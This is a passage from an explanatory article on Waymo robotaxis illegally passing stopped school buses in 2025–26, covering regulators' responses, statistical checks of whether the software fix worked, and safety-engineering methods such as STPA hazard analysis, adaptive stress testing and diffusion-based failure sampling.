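While children get on or off an American school bus, the bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a small hinged stop sign. Traffic in both directions generally has to wait until the arm folds back. Driving past is a violation, but it rarely causes harm. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023, according to an NHTSA statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. None of the known Waymo violations injured anyone, so anyone judging the update has to count violations.

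### Atlanta, Austin and the November update

Atlanta's school district recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses six times between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In Austin, Texas, bus cameras filmed 19 illegal passes between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after news coverage of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes the car coming out of a side street next to a stopped bus and pausing. It then drove around the front of the bus and down the other side, passing close to children getting off.

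Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and moved the car while the bus's stop arm was still out. The rule about priority vehicles and the new prediction method may each have been sensible separately. Prediction software is usually learned, so an engineer could not have discovered by reading the new version that it would interfere with waiting.

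Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident, though the descriptions of the two don't quite match. Its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in illegal passes. The company installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars in stages from 5 to 17 November.

Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, all for violations between 25 September and 14 November. That leaves at least seven of Austin's 19 that it did not link to the fault, and the Atlanta case in May came three months before the release that Waymo blamed. So there was probably more than one cause from the start, and correcting this fault perfectly would not have brought the count to zero.

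### The request to stop driving at bus times

On 20 November the Austin school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Austin ISD (2025) noted that five of the 19 violations happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that updates were in place, and concluded that the updates were not working. But the last of the 19 was on 14 November, when Waymo was still installing the update, so the cars involved may have had the old software.

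Waymo declined to stop, and the district's police chief said the company did not accept the district's assessment of the risk (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). On 24 November, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had paused or planned to, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December, but said the update was sufficient and it would not suspend service near schools (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025).

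By 5 December, the completed update had been in use for 18 days, including the Thanksgiving holiday. Peña's statement did not include the number of school buses the cars had encountered or a rate for human drivers, so outsiders could not check the comparison. A full pause would not have shown whether the update worked either, because the cars would not have encountered any school buses. Waymo could have put a staff member behind the wheel during bus hours, which would have protected the children while still letting the company count encounters.

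The November update and the December recall were the same fix, though some later coverage treats them as two attempts. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December as the formal record of software it had already installed.

### The violations that followed

Waymo had received its 20th Austin citation by 1 December, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. Early that month the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars and worked with the buses for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that there were "another two or three violations" afterwards (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

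Waymo told The Independent that the session was to collect data on light patterns and conditions. The fault in the recall made waiting cars move off too early and did not involve a failure to recognise a bus's lights, so Waymo was apparently looking into a second problem. Hafezizadeh also said that some cars had passed a bus without stopping at all, which the recall fault does not easily explain.

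The best-documented violation happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car approaching a bus from the opposite direction on a five-lane road. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three cars going the same way as the bus drove past it. The Waymo then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

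This violation is poor evidence that the November correction failed, because the software stopped the car and kept it stopped until a person gave the wrong answer. However, it is good evidence that the whole system, including its staff, was still unsafe around buses. NHTSA had defined the system this broadly in December, when it asked Waymo about software, hardware and anything else "on or off the vehicle" that contributed to the driving.

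Published counts for Austin differ mainly because they were made on different days:

| Date | Violations in Austin since August 2025 |
|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | 19 |
| 1 December | 20 |
| 19 December, after violations on the 11th, 13th and 19th | 23 |
| 12 January 2026 | 24 |
| 14 January | 25 |
| Early March | 25 |

The December dates come from FOX 7 Austin. The 13th was a Saturday, so that date may be a mistake or the bus may have been on a weekend trip. The NTSB mentions the 14 January incident, and a district police official gave The Texas Tribune (2026) the total of 25. Blad reported that Atlanta's count had risen from six to nine by late January. News stories from November 2026 still give 19 and six, the totals from a year earlier.

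### The regulator returns

NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo cars on 6 November 2026. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate, and opening one does not mean that NHTSA has found it inadequate. NHTSA opened this one because "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

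In the public counts, by contrast, most violations came before the update. At most six of Austin's 25 and three of Atlanta's nine came after it, or nine of 34 in total. NHTSA must therefore have counted incidents that the districts had not made public, perhaps from Waymo's own records. NHTSA's document lists eight citations from Austin but keeps the manufacturer's count and the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

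Even if most incidents came after the update, they may have become less frequent, because the later period is much longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 20 incidents in the ten school weeks before the update and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the update, but the weekly rate fell by more than half, from 2.0 to about 0.9.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, particularly because all 519 of Austin's buses have cameras. But schools were on summer holiday for about two and a half of those months, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it. Waymo said the first known case of the recalled fault did not lead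 to a citation.

### Do human drivers learn faster?

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the Austin district's police, told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning." He told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people ticketed for passing a bus in the first semester did not get a second ticket, whereas Waymo kept getting them.

The comparison treats a whole fleet as if it were one driver. A person who gets a ticket in October may encounter only a few stopped buses before Christmas, while Waymo's cars together encounter many. The table illustrates how much this matters, using only invented inputs.

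| | One ticketed driver | The whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped buses met after the first ticket | 10 | 10,000 |
| Chance of passing each one illegally | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Further violations expected | 0.02 | 5 |
| Chance of no further violation | 98% | 0.7% |

If the driver's chance of passing a bus was also 1 in 500 before the ticket, the driver has learned nothing and still has a 98% chance of a clean record. The fleet is a quarter as likely as the driver to offend at each bus, yet it is almost certain to offend again. With different numbers, the fleet could be more dangerous than the driver, so the 98% figure doesn't show which is safer.

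A fair comparison uses violations per encounter, meaning the number of illegal passes divided by the number of times a vehicle met a bus with its stop arm out. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked for something close to that count of encounters when it told Waymo to state how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. The nearest public figure is Peña's statement, reported by Blad, that the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. That figure doesn't separate Austin from other cities, or buses with the arm out from buses that had only stopped.

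Without knowing Waymo's share of encounters with stopped buses, we can't tell whether its cars pass them more or less often than the average vehicle. By mid-January Waymo had received 24 of more than 7,000 tickets in Austin, or about 0.3%. If its cars accounted for one in 1,000 encounters there, they were passing stopped buses more than three times as often as the average vehicle, but if they accounted for one in 100, they were doing so about a third as often.

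Pickford's complaint is still partly justified. A ticket corrects at most one person's behavior, but a violation by one Waymo can reveal a fault that the whole fleet shares, and one update can remove it from every car. It is therefore reasonable to expect a fleet's violation rate to drop sharply after a correction. Checking this requires the fleet's own record before and after the update, but no figures on human drivers.

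### Comparing rates before and after

Suppose a fleet commits k₁ violations in n₁ encounters before a correction and k₂ violations in n₂ encounters after it. The two rates are k₁/n₁ and k₂/n₂. To find out whether a fall could be luck, assume that the correction did nothing. Each violation would then have had the same chance of landing in the later period, namely

n₂ / (n₁ + n₂),

and the binomial formula gives the chance that k₂ or fewer of them landed there.

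Waymo's encounters in Austin are not public, so this section uses school weeks as a proxy. There were 19 violations in the 13 school weeks from the start of term to the end of the update. The next table assumes three weeks of holidays after the update and counts the 20th violation as occurring after it, although only the date by which the citation arrived is known.

| Counting up to | School weeks after the update | Later violations expected if nothing had changed | Later violations recorded | Chance of so few |
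|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January 2026 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 6 | About 1 in 3 |
| Early March 2026 | 12.5 | 12.3 | 6 | About 1 in 100 |

In mid-January, Austin's record gave almost no reason to think the update had helped, so Waymo needed evidence from elsewhere to support its claim of "material improvement". By March, the improvement was fairly clear.

However, all six later violations happened by 14 January, and the next seven weeks had none. Something that changed in the winter may have helped more than the November update. It could have been newer software based on the December session, or better instructions for remote staff. This is only a suspicion, because choosing the dividing date after looking at the data exaggerates the contrast. Violations per school week are also a crude substitute for violations per encounter. If Waymo had doubled the number of cars it ran in Austin, a steady weekly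 count would have meant that the rate per encounter had halved.

### How to test a correction before release

After correcting a fault, a team should first replay the original event with the old software. For Waymo's fault, this means feeding the recorded sensor data from a September violation to the August release and checking that the car moves off too early. Once the old software reproduces the failure, the team can run the corrected version. In its letter, NHTSA asked for much of the material this requires, including video from at least 30 seconds before each violation and a display of the car's planned path alongside the movements it predicted for other road users.

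Passing the replay shows only that the car would now behave properly at one bus on one morning, so the team has to vary the scene. NHTSA's letter covered buses that were about to load or unload, buses that were loading or unloading, buses that were finishing, and any bus with its arm out. Those four situations, three directions of approach, seven makes of bus and three kinds of light give 252 combinations, even without other traffic. The December session provided eight hours of car time, which is less than two minutes for each combination. The team therefore has to do most of this work in simulation and use real buses to check that the simulator shows the lights and stop arms correctly.

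The tests should also include situations where the correction could do harm. Waymo's update stopped the cars from putting the courtesy rule ahead of waiting for a bus, but that rule exists for good reasons. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer moved the car. Nothing suggests that the school bus update was responsible, but anyone who makes cars less likely to move should test what happens when an ambulance comes up behind a car that is waiting for a bus. Someone also has to decide beforehand what the car should do.

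Regression testing means rerunning old tests to find out whether a change has broken something that used to work. Waymo's fault was a regression, since a change to prediction disrupted the way the cars waited for school buses. The recall report does not explain why testing before the August release missed it. To prevent a repeat, a team adds a test for every past failure to a permanent collection and runs the whole collection on each new version, even when the changes seem unrelated to school buses.

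When learned software is tested on a collection of stored scenes, the total score can hide new failures. Suppose the old version fails 40 of 10,000 scenes and the new one fails 25. The correction might have fixed 15 scenes and broken none, or fixed 30 and broken 15. The team should compare the versions scene by scene and examine every scene that went from pass to fail. If the software chooses partly at random, they should run each scene many times.

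### Testing the people who help

Correcting the software does not prevent wrong answers from remote assistance, and these can be enough to make the correction fail. Suppose that a car asks for help at one stopped bus in 20, that the staff wrongly tell it to go in one answer out of 100, and that it always obeys. Wrong answers would then cause a violation at one bus in 2,000, even with perfect software. A correction that makes cars wait longer may also make them ask for help more often, which would increase the number of wrong answers.

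Engineers could also test the remote staff's part by showing the 12 January recording to other staff, with the same picture quality and time pressure, and counting the wrong answers. They could try different questions too. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. The remote agent may also have taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus was not loading, though the NTSB had not determined why the answer was wrong.

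If the car's cameras detect an extended stop arm, it may be safer for the software to ask a second person before moving than to rely on a single "No". NHTSA asked Waymo for the criteria that the software or remote staff use to decide when a car can pass a stopped bus. A tester needs those criteria to know which decisions to test.

### How many clean encounters are enough

Before releasing a correction, the team should write down what result would count as success. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that the cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 2,000. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 6,000 encounters without a violation. The team can also choose a longer test that allows a few violations:

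| Violations allowed | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 12,600 |
| 3 | 15,500 |

It has to choose the row in advance, because a team that keeps counting until the record looks good will usually succeed. A fleet that passes one bus in 2,000 on average has only a 5% chance of getting through 6,000 encounters without passing any. But if the team checks 20 separate blocks of 6,000, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one block with no passes. "No citations since March" has a similar weakness, because the count starts after the last citation. Several months without a citation are still some evidence, but they would be stronger evidence if Waymo had named the starting date and the target before the period began.

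Because the encounters have to resemble later use, the team may also want separate targets for the conditions in which earlier violations happened.

### Watching after release

Installing an update in stages allows a better comparison than looking at results before and after it, because cars with the old and new software drive on the same streets, in the same weather and under the same school timetable. From 5 to 17 November, some of Waymo's cars had the update and others didn't. Suppose that half the encounters in that period involved updated cars. If the update made no difference, the chance that all five violations the district complained about involved the old software was 1 in 32. Waymo must know which version each car was running, and NHTSA asked for the version in every incident. Five violations are too few to establish whether the update worked, but knowing the software version in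 each would have been more informative than the argument about it.

Staged installation is most useful if the company chooses at random which cars to update first. If it starts with all the cars in one city, a difference between the updated cars and the rest could be due to the city rather than the update.

After release, the team should keep counting both violations and encounters, and investigate each violation separately. A car that moves off by itself while the bus's stop arm is out may mean that the correction failed. A car that stops and then obeys a wrong answer suggests a problem with remote assistance, and a car that never slows down may not have recognised the bus. If the team combines these three faults into one total, a successful correction of the first can look like a failure, or a rise in one fault can go unnoticed because another has fallen.

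Someone outside the company should also count violations. Waymo's monitoring found a violation that brought no citation, and Austin's bus cameras gave the district evidence that did not depend on Waymo. Neither record is complete, but comparing them can reveal events that one recorded and the other missed.

The counting also has to continue through later updates, since each one can make the earlier record out of date. The August 2025 release unintentionally changed how the cars behaved around school buses, and a later release could do the same.

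## Listing possible harms before deployment

Some of Waymo's cars had already pulled away from a stopped school bus before the company learned that they might do so. Before anyone tests its system, a team can list the ways the system could cause harm. Testers can then use the list to look for faults like this one earlier.

Engineers have traditionally listed possible harms by asking how each part might break, which misses accidents in which every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down its engines on landing. Engineers expected the leg sensors to give false signals as the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software requirements. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

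Their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the harm and works back to the human or machine decisions that could cause it. The example below, which is not Starship's own analysis, illustrates the method with a delivery robot at a kerb.

### Losses and hazards

The team begins by listing losses, meaning outcomes that anyone with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. For the robot, these might be injury to anyone, damage to property and a failed delivery. It helps to ask people other than customers, such as a bus company, which would probably mention standing passengers who could fall if a bus braked hard to avoid the robot.

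Next come the hazards, the states of the system that could lead to a loss. Designers must have some control over a hazard, so "a bus is coming" doesn't qualify. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than about ten hazards, worded without reference to any component, because naming the camera at this point makes it easy to overlook causes elsewhere. Two are enough for the kerb:

- The robot is in the road, and approaching traffic has no time to slow down gently.
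- The robot is standing where it blocks people or vehicles.

The team reverses a hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the robot must not be in the road unless approaching traffic has time to slow down gently". They also write a constraint for when the first one is violated. For example, a robot caught in the road must detect this and get out of the way.

The team also has to define the operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions the robot is meant for. If the robot will work in Tallinn in winter, the list of harms needs entries for ice and dark afternoons.

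### Who controls what

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information they get back. Here we assume that the robot can ask a remote assistant for help.

| Controller | Commands | Information it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Driving policy | Go, wait | Camera images, position, wheel speed |
| Remote assistant | Permit or forbid a crossing | Video and the robot's question |
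| Engineers | Retrain the policy, release or withdraw a version | Test results, incident reports |
| Managers | Open or close an area, set staffing | Delivery figures, complaints, accident reports |

The diagram can reveal problems before any further analysis. Here the engineers decide when to release a new version, but they would not learn from anything in the last column that a robot had crossed an empty street on red.

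### Commands that would be unsafe

A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the team checks each command against all four.

| | Policy commands "go" | Engineers release a new version |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The robot pauses halfway across and doesn't restart | A known fault stays in the fleet |
| Given when it is unsafe | The robot sets off on red as a bus approaches | The version fixes one fault and introduces another |
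| Too early, too late or out of order | The robot sets off with three seconds of green left on a crossing that takes five | The version goes out before the night tests finish |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The robot stops in the road when a pedestrian steps in front of it | The release stalls, and two versions behave differently at the same junction |

Each entry has to state the circumstances that make the action dangerous, because "go" is harmless on a clear road with a green light. The team can't delete "sets off on red" just because bus drivers usually brake or another safeguard would probably catch the mistake. For this reason, Leveson and Thomas call STPA, which assigns no probabilities, a worst-case method.

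Treating a new version as a command is particularly useful for learning agents, because retraining can have side effects. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) does this for systems built on language models, applying the same kind of checklist to data scientists' changes to the model. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the approach to a software agent whose surrounding software can request a human audit of a suspicious solution. The software might never request the audit, or request it only after the solution has run. It might also keep an audit open so long that work backs up, much as Waymo's requests for confirmation backed up in San Francisco.

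### Why would the robot set off on red?

In the last step, the team works backwards from each unsafe command to its possible causes, which STPA calls loss scenarios. The right-hand column below adds a test for each one.

| Where the cause lies | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Dirt on the lens hides the red lamp | Cover part of the lens |
| Interpretation | The policy confuses a lit billboard with a green signal | Vary the background |
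| Missing case in the data | The policy learned from red lights in moving traffic only | Show it a red light on an empty road |
| Retraining | A version trained mostly on daytime crossings gets worse at night | Rerun old night scenes |
| Another controller | The remote assistant reads the signal meant for cars | Show staff recorded junctions |
| Changed surroundings | The city moves the signal after the company has mapped the junction | Compare the map with recent images |
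| Execution | The policy commands "wait", but the robot slides off an icy kerb | Brake on an icy slope |

An investigator who only watched the robot cross on red could not tell whether the missing case or the bad retraining was the cause. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) makes this point about learned components in general, and extends the control diagram to include data collection and training. For the crossing robot, that would mean asking who chose the recordings and what times of day they were made.

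Learned policies also make this step harder. In STPA, the analyst identifies what the controller had estimated about its surroundings when it gave the command, for instance that the light was green. A learned network may contain no separate estimate of the light's colour, so the analyst has to guess and then test the guess.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers harm caused by inadequate specification or performance rather than by a broken part. It divides scenarios into four areas, which suit a delivery robot just as well.

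| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | Area 1: crossing on green in daylight | Area 4: an unusual kerb that nobody considered but the robot handles |
| **Unsafe** | Area 2: a red light in front of a lit billboard, once the company knows about it | Area 3: the same scene before anyone knew |

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how a dangerous scenario should move from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous) once discovered, and then to area 1 (known and safe) once successfully corrected. Discovery alone does not make the robot safer. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can place scenarios in area 2 before any robot has met them, and automated searches in simulation can add some that nobody listed.

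The standard also covers scenarios that remain unknown. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the maker must set a limit on the remaining risk and show that unknown scenarios stay within it. After release, the maker must monitor the vehicles, partly to check its estimate of that risk.

An update to a learned system can also move a scenario from area 1 to area 3 even if nothing on the street has changed. Waymo's August 2025 release apparently did this for stopped school buses.

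Records of accidents and near misses supply new entries for the list, and a near miss is as informative as an accident. Each record should produce more than one entry. If Starship's account of what happened in Tallinn is right, one entry is "misreads a signal against a bright background", which also covers signals in front of shop windows, festive lights or a low sun.

Developers can also use incident records to estimate how much is still missing from their list. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report describes a new kind of event is the number of kinds seen only once divided by the total number of reports. If 200 reports fall into 30 kinds of event, 12 of which have happened only once, that chance is about 12/200, or 6%. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, and it doesn't measure how bad the new event would be.

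### What incident databases leave out

Most of the useful incident records are private. Siddique (2026) writes in *The Competence Shadow* that organisations usually close their incident databases to outsiders because of legal liability and to protect intellectual property. A new delivery company therefore can't study an older company's near misses and may repeat them.

Public records mostly contain events that hurt someone or attracted the police or a reporter. Suppose a fleet of robots makes 100,000 crossings a day, enters the road on red once per 100,000 crossings, and hurts somebody in one out of 50 of these failures. It fails about once a day, but a public database gains an entry only about once every 50 days. The other 49 failures contain much the same information about the robots' policy as the recorded one.

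Some harm is never recorded as an incident. A wheelchair user who often has to go around parked robots may never report it. An incident database also won't show mistakes that a remote assistant corrected in time, or problems with snow if the fleet has worked only in warm cities. Many public reports omit the software version and the number of uneventful trips.

### From a policy's failure rate to accidents

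A list of possible harms doesn't show which ones deserve the most work. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) built a model that helps decide this for driverless cars. They use "hazard" to mean something on the road that requires braking, such as a slowing car ahead, rather than a condition of the system.

The simulated car is in one of eight states. It is either at an intersection or between intersections, driving above or below 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and braking for a road hazard or not. The team estimated how often cars move between these states from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads. Accidents can happen only in the braking states, and the model counts them as serious at higher speeds and minor at lower ones.

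In one set of experiments, the car detected every road hazard immediately, but its driving policy sometimes responded wrongly. Let λ be the policy's failure rate per hour of braking, s the share of time spent braking, and T the hours driven. A simplified version of the model gives

chance of an accident ≈ 1 − e^(−λsT).

Popov and colleagues calculated the chance of an accident over 9,100 hours, a little over a year of non-stop driving. It was more than 3% with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and well below 1% with a rate of 10⁻⁶. If the car spends about 35% of its time braking, the simplified formula also gives about 3% for the higher rate, and it gives about 0.3% for the lower one. The paper's 3% consists of about 1.2% for serious accidents and 2% for minor ones. In one place the paper gives 1.2% for minor accidents too, but the total would then be less than 3%.

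The team considers 3% poor, but it equals about 3.6 accidents per million hours, and the paper's threshold for matching an average German driver is fewer than 10. The comparison makes the car look too safe, because the experiment assumed perfect detection and the model leaves out accidents that no automated car could avoid.

The team also concluded that the policy's reliability matters far more than late detection, but this conclusion depends heavily on the numbers they chose. In one of the experiments that combined the two, the car was late to detect one road hazard in 10,000, and its policy then failed at a rate of 10⁻³. Late detection therefore contributed a failure rate of roughly 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the 10⁻⁵ from ordinary policy failures. If detection were late for one road hazard in ten, it would contribute 10⁻⁴ and matter more than ordinary policy failures. The team describes its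 detection figures as probably very optimistic.

The model includes only one type of road hazard, and it assumes that rates never change and that driverless cars will meet hazards as often as human drivers do. The paper recommends it for early design, when a company must decide how reliable each part needs to be. Once a fleet has driven enough for its accident rate to be measured directly, the measured rate is more precise than the model's estimate.

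### Lists written by language models

Experts take a long time to write these lists, so companies have begun to ask language models for them. In early trials, ChatGPT missed some things that people had found. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a workshop presentation, compared ChatGPT's analysis of a satellite with one by human practitioners and found omissions in ChatGPT's that persisted through every round of prompting. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues studied its use on automatic emergency brakes and electricity management. They judged ChatGPT inadequate alone, but thought that experts who worked with it repeatedly might do better than experts without it.

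Later studies used stronger models and still found large gaps. HAZOP is an older method that looks for deviations such as too much pressure. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models a diagram of industrial pipework and compared their worksheets with an expert's. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, reported that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, failed to consider the system as a whole, which is the main purpose of STPA.

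The largest comparison is *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,000 analyses by certified car-safety engineers and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. All the cases involved a car that applies power when it shouldn't, in different traffic and weather. The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but their accounts of how the fault would lead to harm matched the engineers' poorly, often because they left out important details of the situation. The best score for these accounts was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

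The models were also poor at rating risk. On a measure that gives each risk class equal weight, the best model scored 0.261 out of 1. Of the cases that engineers had placed in higher classes, the models put 14.9% in the lowest class, which requires no special safety measures. That share rose to 41.0% when the models were asked to write out their reasoning first. Newer models may do better, but for now a model's list is more useful for suggesting hazards than for ruling them out.

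Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from a model's list of hazards will spend most of the time checking its entries and be slow to think of others. He recommends having people and models write separate lists, then merging them. If an engineer alone would find 60% of the hazards and a model would independently find 50%, the merged list would cover 80%. If the engineer instead reads the model's list first and then finds only a fifth of what it missed, the total is 60%, the same as the engineer would find alone. Siddique's argument is theoretical, and real lists will overlap more than in this example because people and models learn from many of the same accidents.

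### What nobody imagined

Even a merged list can't contain an event that nobody imagined. Leveson and Thomas reply that analysing control doesn't require anyone to foresee each event. They call their four types of unsafe command "provably complete" because a command can only be missing or have the wrong content, timing or duration. An analyst can therefore write "sets off on red as a bus approaches" without thinking of a billboard that might confuse the robot's signal reader. If the team responds by making the robot also check for approaching traffic, that check helps no matter what caused the confusion, provided that the robot detects the bus.

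This is a good reason to use STPA, but the proof covers only the types of unsafe command. People still have to think of the losses, the controllers and the circumstances. An analyst studying one Waymo car in San Francisco could have listed "waits too long for an answer" and judged it a nuisance. The analyst would see the danger only if the diagram showed hundreds of cars sharing the same remote staff.

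Leveson and Thomas also report that, in many comparisons, STPA found every cause that older methods found and many more. Leveson developed the method, and the handbook gives no figures for these comparisons. Finding more causes than another method also doesn't show how many causes STPA missed. Siddique points out that nobody can verify before deployment that a list is complete, and that five experienced engineers will analyse the same system in five different ways. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applied STPA and related methods to advanced AI systems, therefore presents its scenarios as candidates and not as a complete list.

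The problem is worse for robots that take open-ended instructions. *ARGOS* (2026) argues that automated hazard analysis usually starts from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", whereas a general-purpose robot's behaviour depends on what its user asks for. It proposes identifying the hazards of each request from the attributes of whatever the request involves. A delivery robot at a kerb only has to go or wait, so a team can examine both commands in many circumstances. If a household robot accepts any request, the team may have to limit it to instructions they have analysed.

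## Searching for failures in simulation

After listing a possible harm, such as "sets off on red as a bus approaches", a tester still has to find which bus speed, timing and sensor error would make a particular robot do it. A simulator can try many combinations, but nearly all will be harmless if the tester draws them at random. Researchers have therefore built programs that learn from each simulated episode what to try next. Most of these programs only need to run the agent and observe what happens, which suits learned policies because their inner workings are hard to read.

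### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) sets a second learner against the system under test. At each time step, this learner chooses a disturbance, meaning anything in the surroundings that varies by chance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next step. The simulator then calculates how the tested system responds. The second learner improves by reinforcement learning, while the tested system stays the same.

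Finding any collision at all is too easy. An oncoming car can always swerve across the road too late for anyone to react. The method therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. If s is the state of the simulation, x the disturbance and p(x | s) its probability density, the reward is

- R_E, if the episode ends in a failure;
- −d, if it ends without one;
- log p(x | s), at every earlier step.

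R_E is a fixed bonus. The miss distance d measures how close the episode came to failure, for example the smallest gap between two vehicles. Without d, all harmless episodes would earn the same final reward, which would not distinguish near-collisions from the rest. The third term favours likely disturbances. The probabilities of independent events multiply, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the sequence with the largest sum of log-probabilities is the most probable.

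The gap between R_E and −d has to be large enough that an unlikely collision receives more reward than a likely safe episode. After finding a collision, the learner can increase its reward only by finding a more likely one, because the reward does not depend on how violent the collision is.

Suppose the disturbance is an error in a pedestrian's measured position, and errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An error of k × σ lowers log p by k²/2 compared with no error. Three successive errors of σ therefore lower log p by 1.5 in total, while a single error of 3σ lowers it by 4.5. If both mislead the car equally, the learner will choose the three small errors, because they are e³, or about 20, times as likely.

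Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions. They had only the finished program and could not inspect its internal state, so their learner chose the seeds that the simulator used to generate random events. The list of seeds was enough to replay any failure exactly. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk.

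Another version runs two systems side by side and rewards disturbances that make only one of them fail, which is useful for checking updates. Before its August 2025 release, Waymo could have searched for scenes in which the new software drove away from a school bus and the old software waited.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Adaptive stress testing looks for one best answer, so a team that corrects the failure it finds may leave others untouched. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, instead tried to draw a sample of all the ways a system fails, with likelier failures appearing more often. The distribution they wanted is

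p*(x) ∝ 1[ρ(f(x)) ≤ r_fail] × p(x).

Here x is a sequence of disturbances and f(x) is the resulting simulated episode. The robustness ρ measures how far the episode was from failure, and r_fail is the threshold at which an episode counts as a failure. The bracket equals 1 for failures and 0 otherwise, so the formula removes every safe episode and keeps the natural probabilities of the failures.

To sample from this distribution, the team used a diffusion model, the type of network many image generators use. Training adds noise to examples step by step, and the network learns to reverse the process so that it can turn pure noise into a new example. Here the examples are sequences of disturbances, each labelled with the robustness it produced.

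The program first simulates random disturbances, most of them harmless, and sets a threshold that separates out, for example, the half that came closest to failure. It trains the diffusion model and uses it to generate new sequences meant to have robustness between that threshold and failure. It then simulates these sequences, lowers the threshold and trains the model again on the episodes closest to failure. The cycle stops when the threshold reaches r_fail.

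To check the result, the team needed a large collection of true failures. A simulated lunar lander missed its pad in only about one of every 1.8 million random landings, so the team ran two billion, which took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. Diffusion sampling used 100,000 landings. That many random landings would have had only about a 5% chance of including even one failure.

| Test problem | Method | Generated episodes that failed | True failures with a similar generated one |
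|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91.2% | 3.1% |
| Lunar lander | Diffusion sampling | 66.7% | 87.6% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | Adaptive stress testing | 41.0% | 0.2% |
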